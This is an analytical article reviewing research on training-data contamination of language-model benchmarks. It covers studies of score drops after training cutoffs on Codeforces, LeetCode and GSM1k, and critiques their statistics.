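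Li and Flanigan's result for the 51 pairs is weaker because they excluded five later pairs in which the model could generate examples. Three of those were GPT-3 versions on FOMC, which scored between 54.0% and 63.5% against a baseline of 49.4%, among the best results on the later datasets. FOMC may have leaked, since its creators tried it on GPT-3 before releasing it and OpenAI may have trained on their inputs. But if the models were good at the task, the exclusion removed evidence that a model can succeed on a dataset it hasn't seen.

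More direct evidence came from a search of the fine-tuning data for Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models made by training LLaMA further. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of the task in SST-2, a film-review test, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that test. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples for RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and its score was 10.6 points higher than LLaMA's. But Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2 points, was on CREPE, for which the search found no examples. Vicuna lost 23.2 points on CB, also with no examples, so fine-tuning changed scores by large amounts for reasons other than these examples.

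The strongest correlation comes from Spider, a 2018 test that asks models to turn questions into database queries. Li and Flanigan first withheld the names of the tables and columns and counted how often a model still produced exactly the reference query. They then supplied the names and measured accuracy. Models with more exact matches were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.88. (A caption in the paper gives 0.88 as the squared correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.94.)

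An exact match is good evidence of memorisation when the table has an unusual name. It is weaker evidence in the paper's appendix example, which asks how many singers there are and is answered by counting the rows in a table called "singer". A better model would guess more such names correctly and would also write better queries when given the names. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they can't determine how much of the accuracy came from contamination. Spider also came out before any of the models' collection dates, so it can't be used to compare seen and unseen datasets.

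Li and Flanigan found another sign of contamination in the change from davinci-001 to davinci-002. Average zero-shot accuracy rose from 61% to 72% on the nine older datasets but fell from 46% to 41% on the seven newer ones. If instruction tuning had made the model better in general, both averages should have risen. They conclude that the improvement was specific to certain older datasets.

With solved examples in the prompt (few-shot), average accuracy rose from 70% to 78% on the older datasets and from 48% to 53% on the newer ones, so the few-shot scores don't show the same split. Accuracy rose on five of the seven newer datasets. The zero-shot fall may therefore reflect a change in how the model answered an unfamiliar prompt, not a loss of ability.

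The timing of the score changes also fits contamination poorly. The training data for davinci-001 ended in October 2019 and that for davinci-002 in June 2021, so by the study's classification, three of the newer datasets became available to the model between the two versions. Zero-shot scores fell on all three but rose on FOMC and NewsMet, which came out after both versions. Li and Flanigan report that the overall fall passes a sign test at the 95% level, but scores fell on only five of the seven datasets and rose on the other two. If each dataset counts once and rises and falls are equally likely, at least five falls would occur about 23% of the time.

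### Fine-tuned accuracy as a measure of difficulty

Newer datasets could be harder, so Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K. They then looked at the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each remaining dataset's training examples. Release year explained almost none of the variation in this accuracy (R² = 0.001), so they concluded that the datasets had not become harder over time.

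With only 16 datasets, the estimate is imprecise and compatible with a true correlation of around 0.5 in either direction. The larger problem is that fine-tuned accuracy measures how well a model can learn a task from labelled examples, while a zero-shot score depends on how well it can do the task from a description.

If the creators of a review dataset had labelled praise "negative" and criticism "positive", a fine-tuned model would learn the reversal from the examples and be as accurate as with normal labels. Measured by fine-tuned accuracy, the two versions of the dataset would be equally difficult, but a model given only the instruction would get nearly every review wrong on the reversed version.

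Real annotation rules are less perverse, but they can still be hard to guess. In NewsMet, the correct label for the headline "President Donald Trump kicks CNN reporter out of Oval Office" is "metaphorical", presumably because nobody was actually kicked. The prompt defines a literal sentence only as one that isn't metaphorical, so a model has to guess whether such an ordinary phrase counts. In FOMC, a sentence about wages rising faster than inflation is labeled "hawkish", which means that it points to tighter policy, although it doesn't mention policy. A model would learn these conventions from thousands of training examples, but it may not learn them from a few lines of instruction.

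Many models probably gave answers that contained no valid label. A model choosing labels at random would score between about 33% and 50% on these tests, yet 20 of the 84 zero-shot scores on the newer datasets are below 10%, compared with three of 108 on the older ones. Hard questions would bring a model's score down towards chance, not so far below it. Failing to give a valid label can lower a score greatly. The original davinci scored 0.3% zero-shot on SST-2 and 91.7% once the prompt included solved examples. SST-2 dates from 2013, so using an older dataset did not help davinci with the zero-shot prompt.

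The majority baseline is also harder to beat on the newer datasets. Only one of the nine older tests has three possible labels, compared with four of the seven newer ones. On average, the baseline is 7 points above random guessing on the older tests and 13 points above on the newer ones. A model with the same slight ability on both would beat the baseline more often on the older tests. The fine-tuning control doesn't correct for this because it uses raw accuracy. A fine-tuned score of 75% would be far above a baseline of 50%, but only slightly above CREPE's 72.8%.

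These problems probably explain part of the gap, but the evidence doesn't show that they explain all of it. Solved examples, which teach the answer format, cut the number of scores below 10% on the newer datasets from 20 to six. They also nearly closed the gap between older and newer datasets when both were released before collection, but datasets released after collection still lagged well behind. FOMC also fits the explanation badly, because it has unusual labels but was one of the newer tests on which models did best. However, its prompt defined each label, and a few solved examples may teach an answer format much better than they teach a rule with many borderline cases.

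### Dependence between the pairs

The 192 pairs are not independent. If NewsMet's labels are confusing, all 12 models will probably do badly on it, and each failure adds another pair to the count. The models are also related. Five belong to the GPT-3 series, and Alpaca and Vicuna are both built on LLaMA and trained on outputs from OpenAI models.

The two groups also contain very different tests. GLUE and SuperGLUE account for 108 of the 136 earlier pairs, while CREPE, FOMC and NewsMet account for 36 of the 56 later ones. A significance test that treats every pair as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

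The gap between older and newer datasets remains when each dataset counts once. In zero-shot tests, three to ten of the 12 models beat the baseline on each older dataset, while zero to four did on each newer one. This shows that the newer datasets were harder for models zero-shot, but it doesn't separate the effect of leakage from those of label conventions and subject matter, because all three vary between datasets.

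Li and Flanigan describe their chronological method as having high recall but low precision. If contamination has raised scores, a comparison by date will probably reveal it, but other causes can produce the same pattern. They consider the searches and extraction tests more precise but likely to miss cases. The extraction test did miss cases in Alpaca, finding no SST-2 or NewsMet examples although the model's fine-tuning data contained both.

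*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tries to control difficulty directly. It asks AI agents to rediscover published scientific findings and sorts 40 tasks into easy, medium and hard. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many of the original claims an agent recovers and how many of its own claims are right. For an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, average scores on findings published before and after the model's cutoff were 61.8 and 61.6 for easy tasks, 38.6 and 31.7 for medium ones, and 18.2 and 22.5 for hard ones. An agent using the smaller o4-mini did better on earlier findings among easy tasks and on later findings among medium and hard ones. Neither agent had a consistent advantage on older material. But the groups are small and the scores vary widely, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

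Another approach measures familiarity instead of accuracy. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) examines how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other items from the same dataset. These items usually help with unfamiliar material but can disrupt recall of memorised material. For benchmarks with yearly editions, the median familiarity score across six models was 5 to 15 percentage points higher for editions from before the cutoff. A harder edition would lower accuracy but wouldn't by itself produce this gap, though changes in style between editions might. Higher familiarity is also better evidence of exposure than of score inflation.

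### Older benchmarks and saturation

Age can also change how well a benchmark separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 60 text benchmarks. Most were chosen from benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025.

They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models score too close together to tell apart. Their index uses the range, which is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, and the estimated uncertainty in a difference between scores:

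saturation index = exp(−(range ÷ uncertainty)²)

An index near 1 means the range is small compared with the uncertainty. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH competition problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a range of 1 point. The uncertainty is about 3.4 points, so the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the range is 11.4 points and the uncertainty is about 9.3 points, so the index is 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when its index is at least 0.7, meaning the range is less than about 0.6 times the uncertainty.

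By this definition, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, and if the two age groups are about equal in size, it amounts to two or three benchmarks. In a regression that included other properties of the benchmarks, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and benchmarks with more items were less saturated. The regression fit the data closely, but that is partly to be expected with many predictors and only 60 benchmarks.

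Age is also correlated with how benchmarks were made. Benchmarks with documented flaws, such as wrong labels, are saturated more often, but they are also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9 for the rest. Multilingual benchmarks seem to saturate less often, but they are also newer, at 32.9 months on average compared with 48.9 for English-only ones. Crowdsourced tests tend to be older than expert-written ones and are more often saturated. Selection may instead make the effect of age look smaller, because developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that no longer distinguishes their models, and some old saturated tests may therefore have dropped out of the sample.

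Akhtar and colleagues attribute the trend partly to "cumulative exposure", but they measured time since release and did not search any training text. During that time, test items can leak, developers can tune their models to a familiar format, and models can get better at the task itself. After adjusting for age, highly cited benchmarks were not significantly more saturated than others (p = 0.12), so the result does not clearly support the idea that popular tests saturate faster because people copy them more.

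### Public and private test items

If leakage were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks with private test items should be less prone to it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but they counted only eight private ones in the first version of their paper and four in the current version. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, the standard error of the saturated share is about 18 percentage points for eight benchmarks and 25 for four. Their result is therefore compatible with secrecy having a large protective effect or none.

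Taken at face value, this would mean that a benchmark can saturate without its items being public. So a cluster of similar scores on an old public test is not evidence of a leak, because models may have converged for other reasons. A benchmark can also have a high index without high scores. LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99, although its leading models score only about 79%.

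The index measures the distance between models' scores, not how inflated those scores are, so the finding doesn't show that leakage is harmless. Suppose five models would each score 70% on a clean test. If a leak raised all of them to 80%, they would still be tied and the index would stay at 1. If a leak raised only one of them, the range would grow from zero to 10 points and the benchmark would look less saturated. Contamination can therefore raise the index, lower it or leave it unchanged.

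Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways that information about the answers can reach a model, and keeping test items private also prevents only one of them, the items themselves entering the training data. A model may still have trained on the source documents or on many problems with the same pattern, learned the outcome of an event it has to predict, or found the answers online during the test. Even private items may leak when researchers run the test on a company's servers, which is how Li and Flanigan think FOMC could have reached GPT-3.

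Comparing two parts of the same benchmark avoids many of these differences between tests. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several cognitive abilities, has a public part and a private part, and it reports a separate ability estimate from each for 47 model configurations. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.97. They were also close to equal, which matters because a high correlation alone would not rule out an equal boost to every model's public score. The median difference was well below the typical standard error for one model, and no model stood out as doing better on the public part.

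This is good evidence that no single model gained a large advantage from training on the public items, but weaker evidence about whether all models shared a boost. If item difficulty was estimated from the same models' answers, a shared boost would make the public items look easier and largely cancel out of the ability scores. GIM is also a 2026 benchmark, so its public items had little time to spread into training data before these models were tested.

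## One series of problems, before and after the cutoff

A contest website that publishes the same kind of problem for years offers a better comparison than two unrelated datasets. Li and Flanigan had to compare film reviews with central-bank statements, which differ in subject, labels and answer format. Problems from one contest series share all three, and if the series runs past a model's training cutoff, researchers can test that model on problems published before and after the cutoff. They still need to check whether the series itself changed over the years.

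Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, programmers began comparing its results on problems from before and after its stated training cutoff of September 2021. Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and reported on Twitter that it solved all 10 from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the chance that all ten solved problems would be the older ones is about 1 in 185,000. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but 20 problems are too few to show what else differed between the sets.

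Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, repeated the comparison with about 8,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. Codeforces runs competitors' programs on a set of test cases, and anyone can read the submitted programs after the contest. The score for each problem was the model's pass rate, the share of test cases its program got right. GPT-4's pass rate was 37% on problems from before its cutoff and 16% on later ones. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the same cutoff, had pass rates of 27% and 13%.

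### The popularity of a problem

Roberts and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models did better on problems with more copies online. They counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public code on GitHub, where many programmers post their solutions. They then fitted this equation separately to the problems before and after the cutoff:

log-odds of passing a test case = a + b × log(difficulty) + c × log(GitHub mentions)

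Difficulty is the site's own rating, and c measures the effect of popularity among problems of equal difficulty. These results usually appear as odds ratios, which are e raised to the power of the coefficient. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 1.044 means that the odds of passing rise by 4.4% each time the logarithm increases by 1, which happens when the number of mentions grows about 2.7-fold.

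| Model | Popularity effect before the cutoff (95% interval) | Popularity effect after the cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.044 (1.038–1.050) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.023 (1.017–1.030) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| Code Bison (Google) | 1.033 (1.027–1.040) | 1.023 (0.978–1.071) |

The GPT-4 figures come from 6,693 earlier problems and 1,378 later ones. The preprint, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), gives 1.045 on 6,738 earlier problems, and the published text still describes the effect as 4.5%. The difference between the versions is trivial, and both give the same figure for later problems.

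The size of the effect is easier to judge as a pass rate. Putting GPT-4's published coefficients back into the equation gives roughly these predictions:

| Codeforces rating | Before, 100 mentions | Before, 10,000 mentions | After, any number of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (easy) | 75% | 78% | 47% |
| 1,700 (medium) | 31% | 36% | 21% |
| 2,600 (hard) | 14% | 16% | 12% |

A hundredfold increase in mentions raises scores by only 2 to 5 points. Scores fall by far more than that after the cutoff on easy and medium problems, but very little on hard ones.

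### Why a vanishing effect is better evidence than a fall

Many things could lower a model's accuracy on later problems. For example, the writers may have made them trickier. That would lower the pass rate on popular and obscure problems alike, which would change a in the equation but give no reason for c to change. Leakage predicts a change in c, because a problem with thousands of copies on GitHub is more likely to be in the training text, but only if those copies were posted before the cutoff.

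An explanation other than leakage would have to account for why popular problems are easier for the model and why this stops in September 2021. Popular problems may use standard techniques that models handle well, but that should be as true of problems from 2022 as of those from 2019.

The mention counts are a weak point in this argument. Roberts and colleagues collected them in July 2023, when a 2022 problem had been public for about a year and a 2012 problem for more than ten years. Accidental matches may make up a larger share of the newer problems' counts, and such noise moves an odds ratio towards 1 even when popularity matters.

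The intervals are also probably too narrow. The regression treats each test case as a separate trial, but a program that misreads a problem will fail most of that problem's test cases. Some problems have more than 500 test cases, so they weigh heavily in the regression without adding much independent evidence. Roberts and colleagues don't describe any correction for this.

In their conference slides, Roberts and colleagues list three conditions for concluding that contamination occurred: a popularity effect before the cutoff, none after it, and a significant difference between the two. Only GPT-4 meets all three on Codeforces. GPT-3.5-Turbo's intervals before and after the cutoff overlap, and Code Bison had only 217 problems from after its cutoff.

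Even for GPT-4, the result is better evidence that some inflation existed than of its size. The predicted pass rate on a medium problem falls by 10 to 15 points after the cutoff, and the popularity effect accounts for only a few of them. The rest could also be inflation, if a model needs only a few copies of a problem to benefit and gains little from more, or it could come from changes in the problems.

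### Project Euler

Project Euler is a website that has published mathematical puzzles since 2001. Solvers normally write a program to find the answer, which is usually a single number. Roberts and colleagues asked the models for the number alone. On 765 puzzles from before the cutoff, GPT-4's popularity effect was 1.476, with an interval from 1.127 to 1.947. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5-Turbo solved any of the 72 later puzzles.

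This result can't show that the popularity effect disappeared, even though it looks like a more dramatic version of the Codeforces result. If a model solves no puzzles, it can't solve popular ones more often than obscure ones. The published table gives an odds ratio of 1.000 after the cutoff, but the interval runs from zero to infinity, so the data can't be used to estimate the effect.

The correct answers before the cutoff are stronger evidence of memorisation. In the slides, Roberts and colleagues say that any success makes them fairly sure the model memorised answers, because the puzzles require computation that it could not run. The site publishes no official solutions, but users publish their own, and the study relied on a public list of answers. The argument is strong for hard puzzles but weaker for the easiest ones, which a model might solve without running a program.

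### What else changed on Codeforces

Several other features of the problems also changed noticeably at the cutoff, so the loss of copied solutions was probably not the only change.

Difficulty had a weaker effect on GPT-4's odds of passing after the cutoff, with the odds ratio for difficulty going from 0.084 to 0.204. This means that doubling a problem's rating cut the odds of passing by about 82% among earlier problems and 67% among later ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Code Bison show similar changes. Leakage could cause this if memorised solutions helped most on easy problems, whose solutions are short and widely posted. Roberts and colleagues also consider changes in the number of test cases, some remaining contamination after the cutoff, and unknown confounds as explanations. They found no sign that difficulty predicted the number of test cases among later problems, and they leave the cause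 open.

The test inputs also grew longer. Codeforces shows competitors a few public test cases and keeps the rest private until the contest ends. The median public input grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, and the median private input grew from 21 to 27. After the cutoff, the models did better on private cases than on public ones, although public cases are usually simple examples.

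A change in format may explain part of this. Many programming problems pack several separate cases into one input, and a program must get every case right to pass. Roberts and colleagues print 32 sample programs in an appendix. Eight of the 16 for later problems loop over cases, and none of the 16 for earlier problems do. Five of the eight with loops are for problems rated 1,000 or below, while the later programs without loops over cases are all for problems rated 1,500 or above. If the full dataset follows the same pattern, later easy problems would have stricter tests, and pass rates would fall most on easy problems even without leakage. The change in format might also flatten the popularity effect, if programmers post solutions to these problems most often. Thirty-two programs are weak evidence, but anyone with the full set of problems could check whether the pattern holds.

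Roberts and colleagues used a chi-squared test on four difficulty bands to check whether the mix of ratings had changed. They report a statistic of 0.073 and a p-value of 0.995, which would mean an almost perfect match. However, they appear to have calculated the statistic from proportions instead of counts, which leaves out the sample size. Multiplying it by the 1,378 problems gives about 100, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 11. So the mix of ratings probably shifted, by around 7 percentage points in a typical band. The regression adjusts for difficulty, which reduces the effect of this shift on its results, but the test doesn't support the claim that the two sets match. After the same correction, Project Euler still shows no significant shift in difficulty, because its later set is so small.

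Another test measured recall directly by giving GPT-4 the name of the site and a problem's ID and asking for the title. GPT-4 recalled the titles of popular problems no better than those of obscure ones. For problems from before the cutoff, the odds ratio was 1.010, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.026. This is some evidence against the idea that more copies of a problem left a stronger memory. But programmers often post a solution without the problem's title, so a model could learn the code without learning which title goes with which ID.

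### LiveCodeBench and the timing of the drop

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo share a cutoff, so a change in Codeforces around September 2021 would affect both at once. Models with different cutoffs provide a better test. Leakage would make each model do worse after its own cutoff, while harder problems would make all models do worse at the same time.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison. It contains 612 problems, each labeled with its contest date, from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and August 2024. A model attempts each problem ten times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass every test.

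The first clear case was DeepSeek-Coder, a 33-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its scores on LeetCode problems fell sharply after August 2023, just before the model's release date as given by Jain and colleagues. The 2024 preprint of *LiveCodeBench* reports that the base version, without instruction tuning, scored about 60% on problems from May and about zero on those from September. A model that good should still solve some easy new problems with general techniques it has learned, so a score near zero suggests that September's problems were also hard, or that there were very few of them.

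Jain and colleagues report drops at other times for three more models: OpenAI's GPT-4o after October 2023, Mistral's Codestral after January 2024 and one of Anthropic's Claude models after April 2024. A single batch of hard contests can't explain four drops spread over eight months, so the staggered timing is stronger evidence of leakage than any single drop.

However, each two-month window contains only about 40 LeetCode problems. For a model that scores around 50%, the difference between two windows has a standard error of about 11 points, so small drops could easily be due to chance. Jain and colleagues tested 52 models but display only a few in this comparison, so some of the others may show no drop, or a drop at a time other than their cutoff.

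The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode. According to the preprint, scores on the other sites stayed fairly smooth from month to month. This pattern fits leakage if LeetCode solutions are more common in training data than solutions from the other sites, as they may be because job candidates practise on LeetCode problems for interviews. The pattern also rules out a general loss of programming ability on recent problems, but a change in LeetCode's contests could still explain the drops.

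*DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports a similar pattern on 180 LeetCode problems from July 2023 to January 2024, which DeepSeek's developers hoped were too recent to be in the training data. Their models and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo both scored higher on the July and August contests, and the developers warned of possible contamination. Both companies' models may have seen those problems, or the contests may have been easier.

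### The same problems in four languages

A model can also attempt the same problem in several programming languages. The underlying puzzle is equally hard in each, but there are far more solutions online in Java than in OCaml or Haskell, which are less widely used.

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025, sorted into six periods. The model's cutoff falls in the middle of that range. In Java, it scored 52.0% before the cutoff and 32.8% after it. In Scala, which mixes object-oriented and functional styles, it scored 35.8% before and 21.6% after. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell stayed roughly level. Lang and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of possible contamination in Java and Scala.

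If the later problems were simply harder, the scores should have fallen in all four languages. Lang and colleagues describe OCaml and Haskell accuracy as low and stable, which raises the possibility that the scores were too low to fall much further. The overall results don't fit that explanation well:

| Language | GPT-4o, all periods | Programs that failed to compile |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 43.7% | 6.2% |
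| Scala | 38.8% | 9.6% |
| OCaml | 36.2% | 21.1% |
| Haskell | 27.2% | 21.4% |

GPT-4o did almost as well in OCaml as in Scala, so its OCaml score could fall about as far. In Java, the odds of success fell by 55%. The same drop in odds would take an OCaml score from 38% to about 22%, which would be easy to see on a graph. Even the lower Haskell score would fall from 30% to about 16%.

Language-specific errors could hide some of the effect of harder problems. About a fifth of the OCaml and Haskell programs did not compile, so they could not run. If these failures were unrelated to problem difficulty, a rise in difficulty would affect only the other four-fifths, and the expected fall would shrink by only about a fifth.

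The flat lines are therefore evidence against harder problems as the main cause, but they are slightly puzzling if the cause is leakage. A model that had memorised a Java solution should be able to use some of its method in OCaml. For the OCaml scores to stay level, leaked solutions must have helped almost only in the language they were written in.

GPT-4o's Scala results can't be a simple step down at the cutoff. Its overall Scala score, 38.8%, is higher than both its quoted score before the drop and its quoted score after it, so its score in at least one other period must have been above 38.8%. With about 120 problems per period on average, the difference between two periods has a standard error of around 6 points. The Java and Scala falls are larger than chance would normally produce, but smaller rises and falls between periods are to be expected.

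*Test of Time* (2026) adds a complication: its authors found that having a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems removed the time pattern.

### How reliable a stated cutoff is

All these comparisons sort problems by the model's training cutoff, which developers give only roughly and sometimes don't give at all. Roberts and colleagues assumed a cutoff of February 2023 for Code Bison because Google had published that date for two related models. Jain and colleagues use a model's release date when they don't have its cutoff, although a developer may stop collecting text many months before release.

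OpenAI has also acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after September 2021. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been trained on more material from after that date than GPT-4, which would explain why its popularity effect shrank without clearly disappearing. Leaked problems in the "after" group raise the model's score on that group and make the drop look smaller.

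Errors in the other direction are just as likely, because some problems in the "before" group are effectively new to the model. Solutions take time to spread after a contest, and a web crawl takes time to collect them, so a model may have seen thousands of copies of a problem from two years before its cutoff and none of a problem from the month before it. This also makes the drop smaller, and a graph would show a gradual decline that starts before the cutoff.

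A gradual decline is harder to attribute to leakage, because other things change gradually too. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions, in which a model predicts an event and is scored against the outcome. All the questions were resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in its training data. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, meaning that a model has better information about the world close to its cutoff, and that information goes out of date. Programming techniques age more slowly than news, so recency should matter less on Codeforces, but the forecasting results show that a before-and-after gap can arise without leakage.

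They also prove that scores and dates alone can't determine the amount of inflation. For GPT-4o's Java results, this means the 52.0% score before the cutoff could include anywhere from zero to 52 points of inflation. Testing more problems would not narrow this range, because the score without the leak would still be unknown. Estimating the inflation requires an extra assumption or a second model.

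One such assumption is that a model's ability to solve problems without leaked answers changes smoothly over time, while its memory of leaked answers stops abruptly at the cutoff. Leakage would then explain any sudden jump in errors at that date. This approach, which economists call regression discontinuity, would suit Codeforces better than the comparison by Roberts and colleagues, which compares more than ten years of earlier problems with less than two years of later ones. A slow change in the format of test inputs would look like a drop in performance in their comparison, but it would not cause a jump in errors between August and October 2021. However, delayed copying blurs the jump, so a small one doesn't rule out substantial leakage among older problems.

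The other option is difference-in-differences, which uses a second model from the same family that has a different cutoff and has not seen any of the problems. Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five other models that had scored higher on earlier questions.

### Yearly competitions and near-perfect scores

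Yearly exams seem convenient for the same kind of comparison. Developers often report scores on the AIME mathematics competition, and readers can compare results on the 2024 edition with results on later ones. The problems keep the same format each year, and every answer is a whole number, which makes grading simple.

Each year has only 30 problems, which makes it hard to compare scores between years. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a typical problem, the difference between its scores in two years has a standard error of about 12 points, so a gap of 20 points could still be chance. Running the model many times on each problem reduces the noise from its varying answers, but not the noise from having so few problems. Adding more models doesn't remove that noise either, because they are all tested on the same 30 problems.

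Human results could show only roughly whether one year's edition was harder. The students change from year to year, and a test can become harder for models without becoming harder for people, as happened when researchers rebuilt the SQuAD reading test with newspaper articles. A new problem may also closely resemble an older one already online, so the later edition may not be fully unseen. Exposure also varies within an edition. Xu and colleagues found copies of only a few of the 2024 problems in web crawls.

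High scores now make leakage harder to detect in any of these series. Leakage can raise a score only as far as 100%, so a model that would solve 60% of the old problems without it could gain up to 40 points, while one that would solve 97% could gain only 3. On a 30-problem exam, 3 points is less than one problem. Leading reasoning models score above 80% on the latest window of LiveCodeBench, according to the tracking site Codesota's page on the benchmark. If older problems are equally hard, leakage could still raise scores on them by up to 20 points.

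Harder problems would leave more room for a difference to show. Jain and colleagues excluded problems above a certain difficulty rating because even the best models of the time would probably have failed them, so the scores would not have distinguished between models. Those problems may now be the most useful ones for a before-and-after comparison of the strongest current models.

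## Writing a new test to match an old one: GSM8K and GSM1k

Problems can change over the years even within one contest series, as the input format on Codeforces apparently did. Researchers can avoid this by writing a new test and matching it to the old one. The most complete attempt to do this for a language-model benchmark is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They took the idea from a 2019 study that rebuilt the ImageNet test set, and spent about $180,000 on writers and checkers.

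The new problems were unpublished, so if the match is good, any gap between a model's two scores is inflation on GSM8K.

### Writing and selecting the problems

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Writers were told not to paraphrase, repeat settings or use any help from language models. One of the new problems is to calculate how much a street performer spends on guitar strings in a year if he breaks three a week and each costs $3.

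To decide how many problems of each length to request, Zhang and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations marked in GSM8K's official solutions. They call this a rough estimate, because the solutions are formatted inconsistently and more steps don't always make a problem harder. For example, five additions in a row may be easier than two steps with confusing wording.

The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. This removed mistakes but probably also some problems that people find hard, so it may have made GSM1k slightly easier. A final audit left 1,375. Their answers were slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, and language models have more trouble with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to match the answer sizes.

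The size of the numbers in a problem can matter a good deal. GSM-Symbolic, another test, consists of 5,000 variants of 100 GSM8K problems, with the names and numbers changed. Its paper reported that models consistently did worse on the variants. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of those cases. GSM1k matches GSM8K in the size of its final answers, but the numbers in its questions could still differ in size.

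### Checking the match

The first check tested whether people could see a difference in style. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems saw sets of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking out the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. That is about 22 extra correct picks, and guessing alone would produce at least that many extra about 6% of the time. Any difference that people can see is therefore small. A model might still detect patterns that people miss, which is why Haimes and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell their two sets of questions apart. Zhang and colleagues' three checks did not include a classifier.

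The second check compared how hard the two tests are for people. Fourteen annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. This suggests that GSM1k is no harder, but with so few annotators the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.4, so GSM1k could be around 10% slower to solve or more than 20% faster. The check also measured people's speed rather than models' accuracy, and as with the rebuilt SQuAD test, a change that people barely notice can still make a test harder for models.

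The third check used models that could not have seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022 but trained on the Pile, which ends in 2020. Each model scored about the same on both tests. However, the largest GPT-2 model solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, or about 12 and 8 problems. Scores this low would hardly reveal a difference in difficulty between the tests.

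Zhang and colleagues also tested Pythia-12B, another model trained on the Pile, and its scores are less reassuring. It solved 3.6% of GSM8K and 2.5% of GSM1k, and with a different prompt 4.9% and 3.0%. The second difference is larger than chance would normally produce, although leakage can't explain it. An equal change in log-odds would take a model from 50% to about 40%, a larger drop than any of the tested models showed. Llama 2 70B scored 55.2% on GSM8K and less than a point lower on GSM1k. The most likely explanation is that Pythia solved only a few very easy problems, which stronger models would solve on both tests, and GSM8K has slightly more of them.

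### Scores on the two tests

Zhang and colleagues report scores for 63 models. The main prompt included five solved examples from GSM8K's training set. A second prompt used eight simple problems from elsewhere and a different phrase to introduce the answer. The table shows some of these scores, with gaps in percentage points calculated before rounding.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with second prompt |
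|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k version) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1% | 55.7% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
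| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the average was about 2 points with the main prompt and 1.5 with the second. With the main prompt, all six of Microsoft's Phi models and nine of the ten models from Mistral did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading models of 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

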